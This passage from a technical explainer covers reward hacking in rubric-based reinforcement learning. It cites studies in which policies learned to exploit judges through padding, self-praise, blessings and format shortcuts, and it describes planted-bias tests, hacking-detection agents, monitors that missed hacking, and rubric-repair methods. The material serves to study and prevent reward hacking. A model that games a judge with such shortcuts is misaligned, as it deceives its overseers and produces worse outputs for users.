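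During training, the designer should plot each criterion's score separately, along with the average summary length, because the total score can rise smoothly while conciseness collapses. Logging the separate scores takes little work. For example, OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments, lets a designer attach a small function that records every component's score without changing how the reward is calculated. The plots should also include the lowest scores, because averages can hide bad summaries.

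Separate plots don't help if the judge is wrong, so a different judge should grade the same outputs at intervals. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark, at a cost per token at least 20 times higher. On medical questions, Sonnet's score for an eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. A judge that was stricter by a constant amount would produce a lower curve with the same shape, so the warning sign is curves that move in opposite directions.

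Both judges still apply the same rubric, so both can miss a quality it leaves out. Comparing outputs with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, tests for such omissions.

People should also read some of the outputs, starting with the shortest and longest from each stage of training. The shortest show whether the policy has learned to avoid errors by saying almost nothing, and the longest show padding and repetition. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' science run, every answer late in training reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which a reader would notice within minutes. Anyone checking summaries also needs the source, because a fluent summary of average length can still omit an important fact, such as a patient's allergy.

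### Planting a known fault

It is hard to test these checks on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the policy started to exploit the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a test environment called CHERRL. It adds a known bias to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

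Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a particular shortcut in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and tested four shortcuts: using specific words, blessing the reader, praising the answer itself, and following a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs, one for each shortcut on instruction following and one for each on health conversations, and none of the runs trained a summariser.

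The policy exploited the shortcut in six of the eight runs. The researchers date the start of hacking to the step when the total reward had clearly diverged from the clean score and the shortcut had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

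| Task | Shortcut | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, the policy learned a shortcut sooner if that shortcut already tended to appear in good answers. This makes sense because training reinforces the whole answer, including the shortcut. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a summariser would quickly exploit a judge's preference for length, since longer summaries usually contain more key facts.

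A bias that appears late in training can still do a lot of damage. Self-praise took 460 steps to appear in the health runs, but the model's final HealthBench score was 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. A designer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed the self-praise.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean and biased parts of the scores. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began. With the better of two underlying models, its estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, an average of 20 per run. General coding agents also detected hacking in every run, but their total errors ranged from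 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six runs, even when they had the total score. A single answer with a blessing at the end looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer has one. Human readers of summaries should therefore also compare outputs from several stages of training.

### Changing the rubric before or during training

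*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer designed to get full marks. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model repairs the rubric. The method accepts the repair only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the bridge article, the first model might write a summary that includes all ten key facts but falsely adds that the bridge has collapsed, which would get full marks from a rubric made only of key facts.

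The researchers measured how often a rubric scored the better of two answers higher in tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Three models trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general chat benchmarks. All the criteria had equal weights, so RubricArmor improves what the rubric checks but doesn't help to set priorities.

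Rubric Dropout leaves the wording alone and hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group face the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria hidden | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
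|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. A designer who used the second judge to decide when to stop training would get most of that benefit without dropout. The gains also varied with model size, and hiding half of the criteria didn't improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model's late medical score. Hiding 60% slightly lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's late medical score, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

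When several criteria check nearly the same thing and one is hidden, the others still reward the same trick. If two duplicates each have an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises that figure to 50%, and doing so further improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

The researchers also tested the opposite approach, which concentrates the reward on fewer criteria. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts the training weights towards criteria from which the current policy can still learn. In the medical test, this method's late score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for leaving the weights unchanged. Focal Reward's changing weights, by contrast, produced gains, although the two methods choose criteria differently and the studies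 used different tests.

For a summariser, dropout could work against a priority ordering. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that it adds the most noise when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. They count this as a benefit, because such a criterion is attractive to exploit. But if faithfulness has 60% of the weight, dropout would disturb it most. A designer could exempt faithfulness from dropout and hide only some of the key facts, though the researchers didn't test this.

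*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric during training. Language models analyse the policy's outputs, store their findings, and search earlier findings before they add, delete, reword, merge, split or reweight criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing. On HealthBench, the best version of AMARIS scored 36.0, compared with 33.0 for the strongest competing method and 31.2 for the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

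A further test shows where the gain came from:

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised during training, without stored findings | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final AMARIS rubric, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Revised during training, with stored findings | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Restarting training with the finished rubric worked almost as well as revising the rubric throughout. Most of the benefit therefore came from better criteria rather than from the timing of the changes. A designer could use one training run to discover the policy's faults, have people review the revised rubric and its weights, and then train a new model with that rubric fixed. The analysis in the revision run uses about 2.7 million tokens per step, but it adds only about 5% to the training time if it runs in parallel.

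If the rubric does change during training, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. A rise could mean that the summaries improved or that the new rubric is easier to satisfy. To tell which, the designer needs to grade the summaries throughout training with a second, fixed rubric whose weights were set in advance according to harm.
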